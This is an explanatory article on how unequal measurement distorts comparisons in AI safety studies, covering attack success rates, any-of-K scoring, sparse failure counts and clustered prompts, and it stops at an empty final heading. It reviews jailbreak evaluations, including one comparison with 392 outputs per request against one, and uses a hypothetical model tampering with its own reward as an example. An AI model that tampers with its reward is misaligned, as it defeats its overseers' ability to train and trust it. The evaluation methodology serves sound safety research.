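# Unequal measurement across compared conditions in AI safety studies

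## What it means to compare two arms fairly

Many results in AI safety research are comparisons. A paper might report that a model complies with fewer harmful requests after a new kind of training, or that one defence stops more attacks than another. Each result compares two measurements, and if the researchers took them in different ways, that may account for some or all of the difference.

Suppose two teams test the same language model on the same 200 harmful requests, and the model has an independent 10 per cent chance of complying on each attempt. The first team sends every request five times and records a failure if at least one of the five outputs complies. It will report a failure rate of about 41 per cent, because the chance that none of the five outputs complies is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59. The second team sends every request once and will report a failure rate of about 10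 per cent. If a paper labelled the first figure "before safety training" and the second "after", readers would see a large improvement even though the model had not changed.

Gaps of this size also occur in real evaluations. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) found that counting success in any of four attempts, rather than in a single attempt, raised scores on one AI agent benchmark by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points.

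### The basic terms

The word *arm* comes from clinical trials, where it means a group of patients who receive the same treatment. In a safety study, an arm is one of the conditions being compared, such as a model, a training method, a defence or an attack. It usually includes more than a model. Huang points out that an agent's score belongs to a whole configuration, which consists of the base model and its prompts, tools, control code, stopping rule, budget and method of checking success. A claim about the models alone needs a study that tries each model with several set-ups and each set-up with several models.

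An *estimand* is the true quantity a study is meant to measure, such as the chance that a model complies with a harmful request drawn from a stated population of requests. An *estimator* is the whole procedure that produces the reported number, called the *estimate*. The procedure includes the prompts, sampling, grading, averaging, and any selection or smoothing afterwards.

Medicine has used these terms for longer and still has trouble with them. Cro, Kahan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, describe a diabetes trial that compared weekly with daily insulin and had two estimands. The first was the effect if every patient had kept to the regimen without extra treatment, and the second was the effect whatever the patients actually did. The estimated difference in glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar, was 0.18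 percentage points for the first and 0.09 for the second. Both estimates can be right because they answer different questions. Cro and colleagues reviewed 255 trials from leading medical journals. None stated its estimand in full, and the reviewers could work it out from the reported methods in only 117.

An estimator's *variance* describes how widely its results would scatter if someone repeated the whole procedure on the same arm many times. Its *bias* is the difference between the average of those results and the estimand. A larger study reduces the random error that variance describes, but it doesn't remove bias, which is systematic error and "would be present even in an infinitely large study", according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*.

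Safety papers most often compare the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful goals for which a judge decides that the model complied. The *judge* may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate, despite its name, counts goals (such as getting instructions for a phishing website) rather than individual attacks, so its meaning depends on how many attempts each goal receives. With one sampled output per prompt, it is a *one-shot rate*. If one compliant output among K is enough to count as a success, it is an *any-of-K rate*, which some papers call "Top-1".

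Repeated attempts matter because a model's outputs vary. The *temperature* setting controls how randomly the model chooses each next token (a word or piece of a word). At zero, the model always chooses the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher settings, the model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply with the same request on another.

### Two conditions for a comparison

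Chouldechova and her co-authors at Microsoft ask when attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They distinguish three kinds of claim. Saying that 65 per cent is more than 40 per cent describes what happened in an experiment. Saying that the gap would persist beyond the experiment's particular prompts and outputs is an inference. Saying that one attack is therefore better, or one model safer, is an evaluation, which is usually the claim a paper makes in its abstract.

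Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two conditions are enough for a fair comparison. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires that the two estimands be worth comparing. One way to check this is to imagine knowing both true values exactly. If the difference between them would not show which model is safer, estimates of them cannot show it either. The second condition, *measurement validity*, requires that each reported rate measure its estimand.

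Neither condition can be checked until the researchers have written down what they are estimating. The paper proposes that they specify a criterion for which responses count as undesirable, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. In an experiment, the judge stands in for the criterion and the prompt list stands in for the distribution, and a poor stand-in makes the measurement less valid. Precise measurement does not make up for a bad definition. If a study defined an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", it could measure this flawlessly and the result would still have no bearing on safety.

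Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a trial that compares survival under a new treatment and under standard care. It makes sense to compare three-year survival in both groups. But if the researchers compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under standard care, a useless drug could look like a good one. Everybody who is alive after three years was also alive after two, so the shorter follow-up can only favor the new treatment. No competent medical study would do this, but comparisons of attacks sometimes make the same mistake. In one comparison they re-examined, one attack had 392 sampled responses per request in which to succeed, and the other had one.

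Using identical procedures is a good default for a fair comparison, but the paper argues that it is neither sufficient nor necessary. If developers train a new version of a system on a benchmark's questions, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in the old and new versions. A fair comparison can also require different procedures, as when a test for toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but different materials for English and French.

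A small coding error can make a shared scoring procedure fail. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) scored two agent frameworks (software that wraps a model in prompts and tools) on a test with two answer options, A and B. One framework's template produced responses averaging one character, while the other's averaged 765. The shared scoring code did not check that the letter it extracted from a response was A or B, which led to an apparent gap of 48 percentage points between the frameworks. A statistical check across many analysis choices missed the error, and it was found only when someone read the raw outputs in pairs.

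### Why a confidence interval cannot repair the comparison

Papers usually print a confidence interval beside each score, but a clear gap between two intervals does not establish a real difference between the arms. In the example of the two teams, with 200 requests each, a standard 95 per cent interval for the difference between their scores would run from about 23 to 39 points. With 20,000 requests each, it would run from about 30 to 32. Both teams tested the same model, so the true difference is zero, and a hundredfold increase in data would bring the interval no closer to it.

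Nothing is wrong with the calculation. An interval allows for the luck of which requests and which outputs the researchers happened to draw, and it closes in on the gap that the two procedures would show on average. That gap has two parts:

*expected reported difference = (true value in arm A − true value in arm B) + (bias in arm A − bias in arm B)*

More data reduces the scatter around the left-hand side but does not change the second bracket. A significance test has the same limitation. In the example, it would correctly reject the hypothesis that the two procedures give equal scores.

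There are two ways to describe the fault in the example. If the quantity of interest is the one-shot rate, the first team's estimator has a bias of 31 points. If each team can choose its own quantity, both estimators are unbiased but their estimands differ. Chouldechova and her co-authors describe such cases in the second way. Under either description, the reader cannot tell from these two numbers whether training helped.

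### The same-model test

The *same-model test* checks for unequal measurement by putting one model through both arms' procedures. The true values are then equal, so the first bracket in the formula is zero, and any systematic difference that remains comes from the measurement. The test can be a real experiment or a thought experiment. Often it is enough to read the two methods sections and ask what would happen to a single model under each.

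Technology companies have for years run A/A tests, which are closely related to the same-model test. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes an A/A test as an ordinary two-group experiment on users in which both groups get the identical product, so that any measured differences "reflect chance or bias". Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* likens it to a drug trial in which everyone takes the placebo. At the usual threshold, chance alone should still produce a "significant" difference about 5 per cent of the time, so one such result proves little and the test must be repeated many times to measure the rate. When Microsoft simulated these tests across around a dozen of its products, 10 to 15 per cent of a typical product's metrics failed to behave as they should. The same-model test differs in that it keeps whatever procedure the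 study used for each arm, whereas an A/A test is meant to put both groups through a single procedure.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares the graders of five safety benchmarks on the same set of responses, which were collected from 13 open models and generated only once. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own grader marked 97.4 per cent of responses unsafe, while the other four marked between about 12 and 45 per cent unsafe. Because all five graded the same responses, the models cannot account for any of that spread.

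By this test, many of the inequalities found in papers are harmless. Suppose one team samples a single output per request, another samples ten, and each reports the average share of outputs that comply. The same model would have the same expected score under both procedures, say 10 per cent. The score from ten outputs will vary less, and a properly calculated interval will reflect that.

*Unequal precision* is a concern when one arm has so little data that a single score is not very informative. With only 20 requests and one output for each, a model that fails 10 per cent of the time will show no failures in about one run out of eight. If the same model were tested in both arms many times, the average difference would still be zero, but a paper normally reports only one comparison, which may happen to use a run with no failures.

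Noise is a bigger problem when someone can choose which run to publish, because the choice turns it into bias. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers entered two identical copies of a model in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built from users' votes between pairs of models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points either way and overlapped, so chance is enough to explain the gap. But a developer who enters both copies and keeps the higher score will, on average, overstate the model's true level.

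The opening example is a *true mismatch*, meaning that the expected scores differ and more data won't close the gap. *Estimator mismatch* more generally means using different estimators on two arms such that identical models could be expected to receive different scores. Whether they do depends on the model. A model that never complies scores zero whether it faces one attempt or five, so a same-model test on a very safe model may show no gap where a test on a middling one would show a large one.

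The table lists the most common inequalities in safety studies. The score is a failure rate, so lower means safer. In a comparison of attacks, "less safe" means "the attack looks stronger".

| What differs between the arms | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Outputs per prompt, when the score is an average | None on average; the arm with fewer outputs has the noisier score |
| Attempts per prompt, when one failure is enough | The arm with more attempts looks less safe |
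| Temperature | No fixed direction for one-shot rates; a higher temperature often raises any-of-K rates |
| Effort spent on the baseline | A neglected baseline makes the new method look better |
| Prompts | The arm with milder prompts looks safer |
| Exclusions | The arm that loses more of its failures looks safer |
| Grader error | The arm whose failures the grader overlooks more often looks safer |
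| Evaluation cadence (how often researchers test a model during training), when they report the worst result | The arm with more tests looks less safe |
| Smoothing of training curves | Heavier smoothing hides brief peaks in that arm |
| Number of runs from which researchers keep the best | The arm with more runs looks better |

### Faults that both arms share

A fault that affects both procedures equally will pass the same-model test. Unlike a mismatch, it cannot create a difference between identical models, but it can distort a real one. If a grader misses half of all failures in both arms, true failure rates of 40 and 20 per cent will be measured as 20 and 10 per cent. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10, but the ratio stays at two to one. A grader that added five points to every score would preserve the gap but change the ratio.

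Medical statisticians have studied the same pattern. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that errors in a yes-or-no outcome pull the measured effect towards zero if they are unrelated to which treatment a patient received and to other errors. The size of this bias depends on the kind of error.

In the simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, tests that missed the same share of infections in both groups but produced no false positives inflated the odds ratio by only 1 to 3 per cent. With a false-positive rate of just 1 per cent, the bias towards "no effect" was noticeable in every scenario. When there were no false positives but the tests missed a larger share of infections in one group than in the other, the direction of the error depended on which group it was.

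A shared fault can also hide almost all of the difference between models. The ForbiddenQuestions grader gave near-ceiling scores on the other benchmarks' prompts too, and the scores varied so little between models that Khan and Hadfield-Menell dropped it from the analyses that needed to distinguish them. Two laboratories that both used this grader would treat their models equally but learn very little about which was safer.

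Unequal measurement is hardest to spot when both arms use the same procedure but it makes more errors on one of them, as when a grader misreads one model's style of refusal more often than another's. The same-model test holds the model fixed, so it cannot reveal errors that appear only when the models differ. Finding such errors requires checking the grader's decisions on each arm's own outputs.

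## Unequal sample sizes when the score is an average

Safety researchers often test one condition far more heavily than the other, for example by running thousands of prompts on the model they trained and only a few hundred on the baseline. When the score is an average failure rate, this difference in sample size does not by itself favor either condition.

As with the two teams that sampled one output per request and ten, the expected score stays the same. A model that complies with 10 per cent of harmful requests can expect to score 10 per cent whether an arm uses 100 requests or 10,000. (Any-of-K rates are different, because they rise with K.)

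What sample size does change is the *standard error*, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from its expected value. For n independent outputs and a failure rate p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). That gives 3 percentage points for 100 requests and 0.3 for 10,000. The standard error of the difference between two independent arms combines both:

*SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)*

The uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is just over 3 points here, and nearly all of it comes from the smaller sample. Splitting the same 10,100 requests evenly would have reduced it to 0.6. A reader who notices only the larger sample will think the comparison is much more precise than it is.

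All this assumes that the researchers chose the sample sizes without looking at the results. If they instead sampled until the first failure and then divided one by the number of attempts, they would report a failure rate of about 26 per cent on average for the same model.

### Zero counts

A small arm is most misleading when it produces no failures at all, because "0 per cent" looks like a precise result. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent prompts produce no failures is (1 − p) to the power n. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

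*upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

If there are no failures in 50 prompts, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, but the upper limit drops to 0.3 per cent if there are none in 1,000.

| Prompts, with no failures | Upper 95% bound (one-sided) | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1% | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% | 95% |
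| 200 | 1.5% | 13% | 82% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | practically none | under 0.01% |

Some papers report a two-sided interval instead, which has a higher upper limit. *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found no safety failures in 90 cases for one model and gave an upper limit of 4.02 per cent, where the one-sided bound would be 3.3 per cent. Comparing a one-sided bound for one arm with a two-sided bound for the other would add a small estimator mismatch.

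In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) started with 200 English requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts, and turned them into a far larger set in 59 other languages, with up to 15 variants of each request per language. The model Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of the English requests and 13.7 per cent of the translated prompts. If its English rate had also been 13.7 per cent, the chance of it complying with none of the 200 requests would have been less than one in a trillion, so the small English sample doesn't explain the gap. Language may not explain all of it either, because the translated prompts also varied some of the wording.

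GPT-OSS-20B also complied with none of the 200 English requests and with 0.4 per cent of the translated ones. The English sample is too small to show whether the two rates differ, since a model with a true compliance rate of 0.4 per cent would comply with none of 200 requests about 45 per cent of the time. On a second test set, with 500 English requests, the same model complied with 0.4 per cent of requests in English and 0.5 per cent in translation.

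For rare behaviors, it can make sense to run more trials on the baseline than on the trained model. Suppose a newly trained model tampers with its own reward in 50 of 50,000 trials, and the baseline never does. If both models had a true rate of one in 1,000, a baseline run of 1,000 trials would still show no tampering 37 per cent of the time. A run of 100,000 trials would essentially never show no tampering, so that result would be strong evidence that training made the difference.

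A clean run gives some evidence even at the size of ordinary benchmarks. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares how probable the result is under different failure rates. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, a clean run is about 14 times as probable from a model that fails 0.5 per cent of the time as from one that fails 1 per cent of the time. If the two rates are 0.05 and 0.1 per cent, it is only 1.3 times as probable.

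Detecting a difference in failure rate between two arms takes more data than putting a bound on the rate in one. Kaur calculates that a study needs about 3,679 prompts in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. With 520 prompts in each arm, the chance is 22.6 per cent, so a study of that size would usually miss the fall.

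When failures are too rare for direct sampling, *importance sampling* may help. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws outputs from a second model that is more likely to produce the harmful behavior. It then estimates the target model's rate of harmful behavior by weighting each output by how much more or less likely the target is to produce it than the second model. If the weights are right, using this method on only one arm need not bias the comparison, but the two arms will differ in precision.

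### When the usual interval fails

The standard formula for a 95 per cent interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on a normal approximation that is poor when there are few failures. Suppose an old model fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts and a new one on none of 50. The formula gives the new model a standard error of zero and puts the improvement between about 3.6 and 6.4 points, well above zero. But a new model that was no better than the old one would have an 8 per cent chance of no failures on 50 prompts. The Newcombe interval, which is more accurate for small counts, runs from a worsening of 2.2 points to an improvement of 6.5.

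Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with known success rates. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) With 100 questions, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 per cent of the time, and smaller samples did worse. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data repeatedly and uses the spread of the results, also performed badly. If the data contain no failures, its interval has zero width, because resampling a list of zeros gives only zeros. Neuwinger and colleagues used a bootstrap and reported an English failure rate of 0.0 for one early version of Olmo, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. That test set came from 500 source requests, so a true rate of about 0.6 per cent would still have been compatible with the result.

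For a single failure rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, available in standard software, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every rate as equally likely. After k failures in n prompts, the Bayesian distribution for the true rate is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). To compare two independent arms, a researcher can draw a few thousand values from each arm's distribution, subtract them in pairs and take the middle 95 per cent of the differences. This works without adjustment when the sample sizes are unequal.

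The paper's title advises against the normal approximation below "a few hundred" data points, but the text sets no firm threshold. In safety work, the number of failures matters as much as the number of prompts. Even with 1,000 prompts, one to three failures put the lower end of the standard interval below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what to use instead. Kaur asks laboratories to report the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider wider than necessary. For an upper bound on the rate of a dangerous behavior, an interval that is somewhat too wide seems better than one that is too narrow.

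### Ratios and worst categories

A claim such as "ten times safer" can be based on very few failures. If one model fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts and another on 1 of 1,000, the ratio is ten, but its exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.4 to more than 400. The difference is 0.9 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 0.25 to 1.7 points. The second model appears safer by both measures, but the ratio is too uncertain to support the claim that it is ten times safer.

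Arroyo Gallego and colleagues gave models information about a user's mental state, together with instructions for responding to it. They counted 6 safety failures in 72 cases with this addition and 1 in 72 without it. Although the ratio is sixfold, they reported the difference as 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7, and were careful not to claim that the addition made the models less safe.

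Unequal sample sizes cause a further problem for ratios, because dividing one unbiased estimate by another doesn't give an unbiased ratio. Suppose the same model, with a true failure rate of 5 per cent, is tested in both arms, and the second arm, whose score is the denominator, has 100 prompts. The ratio should be 1, but it averages about 1.28, even leaving out runs where the second arm has no failures and the ratio would be infinite. A denominator that is too low raises the ratio more than one that is too high by the same amount lowers it. The difference between the two scores still averages zero.

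Reporting only the worst of several category scores also biases a comparison when sample sizes differ. Suppose a model fails 5 per cent of the time in each of ten harm categories. The worst category score will average about 13 per cent in an arm with 20 prompts per category and about 6.5 per cent in one with 500, although both arms have an expected overall average of 5 per cent. The smaller arm looks more dangerous only because its category scores are noisier, which raises the expected maximum. Picking the best-scoring checkpoint from a training run has the opposite effect, making the smaller arm look safer.

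*PresenceBench* tested four models on 90 cases each and recorded 0, 2, 3 and 8 failures. The worst model failed in 8.9 per cent of cases, against 3.6 per cent overall. If all four had shared the overall rate, the chance of at least one reaching eight failures would still have been about 6 per cent. The result is a reason to test that model further, but it is weaker evidence than if the researchers had singled out the model in advance.

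### Prompts and samples per prompt

"1,000 outputs" may mean one output for each of 1,000 prompts or 100 outputs for each of ten. Both designs have the same expected score if the researchers draw the prompts at random, but they are far from equally precise. Prompts differ in how readily they elicit failures, and sampling the same prompt again provides no information about the others. For P prompts with S outputs each, the variance of the average is

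*variance = (between-prompt variance)/P + (within-prompt variance)/(P × S)*

Between-prompt variance measures how much the true failure rate varies across prompts, and within-prompt variance measures how much outputs vary for the same prompt. If these are 0.04 and 0.05, sampling 1,000 prompts once each gives a standard error of √(0.09/1,000), or just under 0.01. Sampling ten prompts 100 times each gives √(0.04/10 + 0.05/1,000), or about 0.064. Treating those 1,000 outputs as independent would produce an interval less than a sixth as wide as it should be.

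Extra samples per prompt still help somewhat. With 1,000 prompts, going from one output per prompt to ten lowers the standard error from 0.0095 to 0.0067, but no number of further samples could bring it below 0.0063. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds that collecting more data from the same design doesn't reduce errors from the choice of temperature, model or scoring method.

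Unequal sample sizes can also bias an average if some prompts are sampled more than others and the researchers pool all the outputs. For example, if half of 100 prompts have a failure rate of 20 per cent and the other half have a rate of zero, the average is 10 per cent. But if the researchers sample each prompt in the first half ten times and each prompt in the second half once, the pooled rate will be about 18 per cent. Averaging within each prompt first, and then across prompts, brings the result back to 10 per cent.

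Kaur gives a published example in which the unit is easy to mistake. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 held-out prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Four prompts in 328 is 1.2 per cent, but the card does not give the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful. Dividing four by 1,640 would not give that share, because the four are prompts and some may have produced several harmful responses. Neither number could be fairly compared with a rival's rate per response.

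Whether the between-prompt variance belongs in the error bar depends on which quantity is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all the questions similar to those in the set. For benchmark accuracy, only the second term of the variance formula counts, so ten prompts sampled 100 times give a standard error of 0.007. For generalized accuracy, the standard error is 0.064. The same data can therefore show a clear difference between two models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST reports for some pairs of models. Safety claims usually concern requests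 that nobody has tested, so their error bars should include the between-prompt variance.

The report also applies *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question, treating the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to simple averages, usually with narrower intervals. It also separates the variance between questions from the variance within them, which can reveal differences that an average hides. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on each of two sets of questions, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent when they repeated a question about tables, but their scores varied more from question to question on that set. This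 method requires more assumptions than simple averaging, and though it provides some ways to check them, a badly specified statistical model can produce narrow intervals that are wrong.

### Comparing the arms prompt by prompt

When both arms use the same prompts, researchers can subtract the scores prompt by prompt before averaging. This *paired comparison* removes the difficulty that the arms share. The number of samples per prompt can differ between the arms, and the variance of the average difference is then

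*variance = (V + W(A)/S(A) + W(B)/S(B))/P*

Here V is the variance across prompts of the true gap between the arms, and W is each arm's within-prompt variance.

If both arms have the earlier variances of 0.04 and 0.05, and their failure rates have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts, V is 0.008. With 1,000 prompts and one output per prompt, the standard error of the difference is 0.0134 if each arm has its own prompts and 0.0104 if they share them. With ten outputs per prompt, these standard errors fall to 0.0095 and 0.0042. If the arms share prompts but one has ten outputs per prompt and the other has one, the standard error is 0.0079. The extra outputs still help, but the arm with one output per prompt limits the gain.

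*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that pairing and repeated sampling work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points to reach the usual significance threshold if the analysis is unpaired and each model answers once. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers reduces this to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang studied tests of correctness, so the gain may differ for refusals. Pairing helps only if prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. This is likely for two versions of the same model, but less certain when one has had training that changes which requests it refuses.

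Pairing also requires the prompts to overlap. If one arm received 1,000 prompts and the other a random 100 of them, the simplest paired analysis uses only those 100. If the 100 were not chosen at random, the arms differ in which prompts they received as well as how many, and their averages may not be comparable.

### Families of related prompts

The variance formulas treat prompts as independent draws, but many safety sets contain families of related prompts, such as paraphrases, translations or variations on a template. A model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the *design effect*, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ for families of m prompts, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives an approximate effective sample size. Kaur notes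 that with families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones.

This limits how much precision a very large arm can add. On their second test set, Neuwinger and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 10.7 per cent of English prompts (interval 7.5 to 14.1) and 10.5 per cent of prompts translated into 43 other languages (interval 8.6 to 12.5). There were 43 times as many translated prompts, and if they had all been independent, their interval would have been less than a sixth as wide as the English one. It is more than half as wide, because the researchers resampled whole families and all the translations come from the same 500 requests.

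Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended standard errors that allow for such clusters, and resampling whole families serves the same purpose. Both methods need a reasonable number of families. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of having few families, using school mathematics problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from ten templates instead of 100, the standard deviation of a small model's score over repeated draws rose from 2.7 points to 9.2. Ordinary confidence intervals stayed about as wide, and the share of them that contained the true score fell from 99 per cent to 51 per cent.

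Resampling whole templates raised that share to 85 per cent, short of the intended 95. In a similar test on programming tasks from two software projects, resampling by project reached 53 per cent, because two projects are too few to give a good estimate of how much projects differ. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation beforehand from other data. For the mathematics problems it was 0.74, which gives a design effect of about 7.7 for families of ten. The 100 problems were therefore worth about 13 independent ones. Multiplying the width of the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect brought their coverage to between 93 and 98 per cent for single-attempt scores.

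## Unequal numbers of attempts when one failure counts

Under the any-of-K rate, a prompt counts as a failure if any of its K attempts fails. When a model fails intermittently, this rate rises with the number of attempts, unlike an average over attempts. The arm with more attempts therefore tends to look less safe or, when the arms are attacks, more powerful.

### How the rate grows

The arithmetic behind the two teams' scores of 10 and 41 per cent works for any prompt. If the model has an independent chance p of failing each time it answers, then

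*any-of-K rate for one prompt = 1 − (1 − p)^K*

When K times p is well below 1, the rate is close to K times p, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles the rate. As K times p grows, the rate levels off because a prompt that has already failed can't count twice.

If every prompt in a test set has a 2 per cent chance of failure on each attempt, the any-of-K rate is 2 per cent for one attempt, 18 per cent for ten and 87 per cent for 100. But a model that always fails on 2 per cent of the prompts and never on the rest would also have a one-attempt rate of 2 per cent, and its any-of-K rate would stay at 2 per cent for every K.

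| Three models with a one-shot rate of 2% | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| A fifth of the prompts fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 13% | 20% |
| 2% of the prompts always fail, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The models differ only in how their risk is spread across prompts. Extra risk adds much more to the any-of-K rate when it falls on a safe prompt than when it falls on one that would probably have failed at some point anyway. For a given one-shot average, the any-of-K rate is therefore highest when all prompts are equally risky and lowest when each prompt either always fails or never does. If we know only that the one-shot rate is 2 per cent, we can conclude only that the any-of-100 rate is between 2 and 87 per cent.

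The way failures are spread across prompts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model fails 1 per cent of the time on every prompt, and another always fails on 5 per cent of prompts and never on the rest. With one attempt per prompt, the first model looks five times safer. From six attempts onwards it looks worse, and with 100 attempts it fails at least once on about 63 per cent of prompts, while the second model still fails on 5 per cent. The comparison is fair at any given number of attempts because both models get the same number, but the ranking depends on which number the researchers picked.

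Differences between the attempts on a single prompt have the opposite effect. Ten attempts with a 2 per cent chance each have an 18 per cent chance of at least one success. If one attempt has a 20 per cent chance and the other nine have none, the average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one success is 20 per cent. An attacker with varied methods can therefore have a higher chance of succeeding at least once over many attempts than the average success rate suggests.

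### Estimating the rate from real outputs

Researchers don't know p. They have a number of outputs, n, for each prompt, of which some number, c, failed. For any k up to n, an unbiased estimate of the any-of-k rate is

*1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k outputs that contain no failure. If one output in ten failed and k is 5, then 126 of the 252 possible groups are free of failures, and the estimate is 0.5. Researchers average these estimates over the prompts to get the score for the arm. Tests of programming ability use the same formula under the name pass@k, with a correct program in place of a failure.

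Putting the observed failure rate, c/n, into the first formula instead gives a result that is too low on average. Suppose a prompt fails half the time, and n and k are both 2, so the true any-of-2 rate is 0.75. A quarter of the time neither output fails, and the first formula gives 0. Half the time one output fails, and it gives 1 − 0.5², or 0.75. In the remaining quarter both fail, and it gives 1. The average is 0.625. The unbiased formula gives 0, 1 and 1 in the same three cases, which averages to 0.75.

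This bias shrinks as the number of outputs per prompt grows, so it can differ between two arms that use the same k. For a prompt that fails 2 per cent of the time, the true any-of-10 rate is 18.3 per cent. The shortcut gives 12.3 per cent on average from ten outputs and 17.6 per cent from 100. If one arm had ten outputs per prompt and the other had 100, the same model would appear about five points less safe in the second arm.

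Some researchers may err in the opposite direction by averaging the failure rate over all prompts and then applying the formula to that average, which treats every prompt as equally risky. For the model that always fails on 2 per cent of prompts, this would give an any-of-100 rate of 87 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent.

The unbiased formula works only up to k = n. Beyond that, no formula is unbiased for every value of p, and any estimate depends on assumptions about how risk is spread. Drawing more outputs than the largest k of interest makes the estimate less noisy. With ten outputs, the estimate of an any-of-10 rate for one prompt can only be 0 or 1, and for the 2 per cent prompt its standard deviation is 39 percentage points. With 100 outputs, the standard deviation falls to 12 points.

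### A comparison of 392 outputs with one

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their new attack with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for the established one, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues went back to the description of the experiment and counted the outputs behind each number. For the new attack, the researchers had drawn 392 outputs per request. A scoring model picked the output with the highest score, and the judge ruled on that one. For the rival, they had drawn one output per request and judged it. The first number is therefore close to an any-of-392 rate and the second is a one-shot rate. (Letting the judge examine every output, instead of the scoring model's choice, would have raised the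 first number only modestly, according to experiments by Chouldechova and her co-authors.)

If a request has a 1 per cent chance of success per output, the chance of at least one success in 392 outputs is 98 per cent. In the same-model test, an attack with a 1.5 per cent success rate on every request would score 1.5 per cent under the rival's procedure, which counts one output per request, and over 99 per cent under the other, which counts a success in any of 392. The difference in the number of attempts could therefore account for almost any gap between the two scores.

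Given these two scores, the new attack could be much better than the rival or much worse. If the outputs for a given request are independent and equally likely to succeed, the new attack's rate of 89 per cent over 392 outputs is compatible with an average one-shot rate from about 0.6 to 89 per cent. Under the same assumption, the rival's one-shot rate of 31 per cent is compatible with a rate over 392 outputs from 31 to almost 100 per cent.

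Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more even comparison. The rival method had produced 500 candidate versions of each request, but the researchers used only the last. They could have drawn one output from each of 392 candidates and counted a success if any output worked.

Two attacks that produce the same number of outputs may not use the same computing time, since one may need far more to prepare each attempt. A study could compare attacks at equal computing time instead of equal K, provided that it set one budget for both arms and reported what each attack achieved within it.

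Such mismatches are easy to miss because the same label can refer to different calculations. Chouldechova and her co-authors found "Top-1" used for two. The first counts a request as a success if any variant of the attack works on it, then averages over requests. The second calculates each variant's success rate over all the requests and reports the highest. If ten variants each work on a different tenth of the requests, the first calculation gives 100 per cent and the second gives 10 per cent. Both scores tend to rise with the number of variants, but at very different rates.

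### Plain resampling as a baseline

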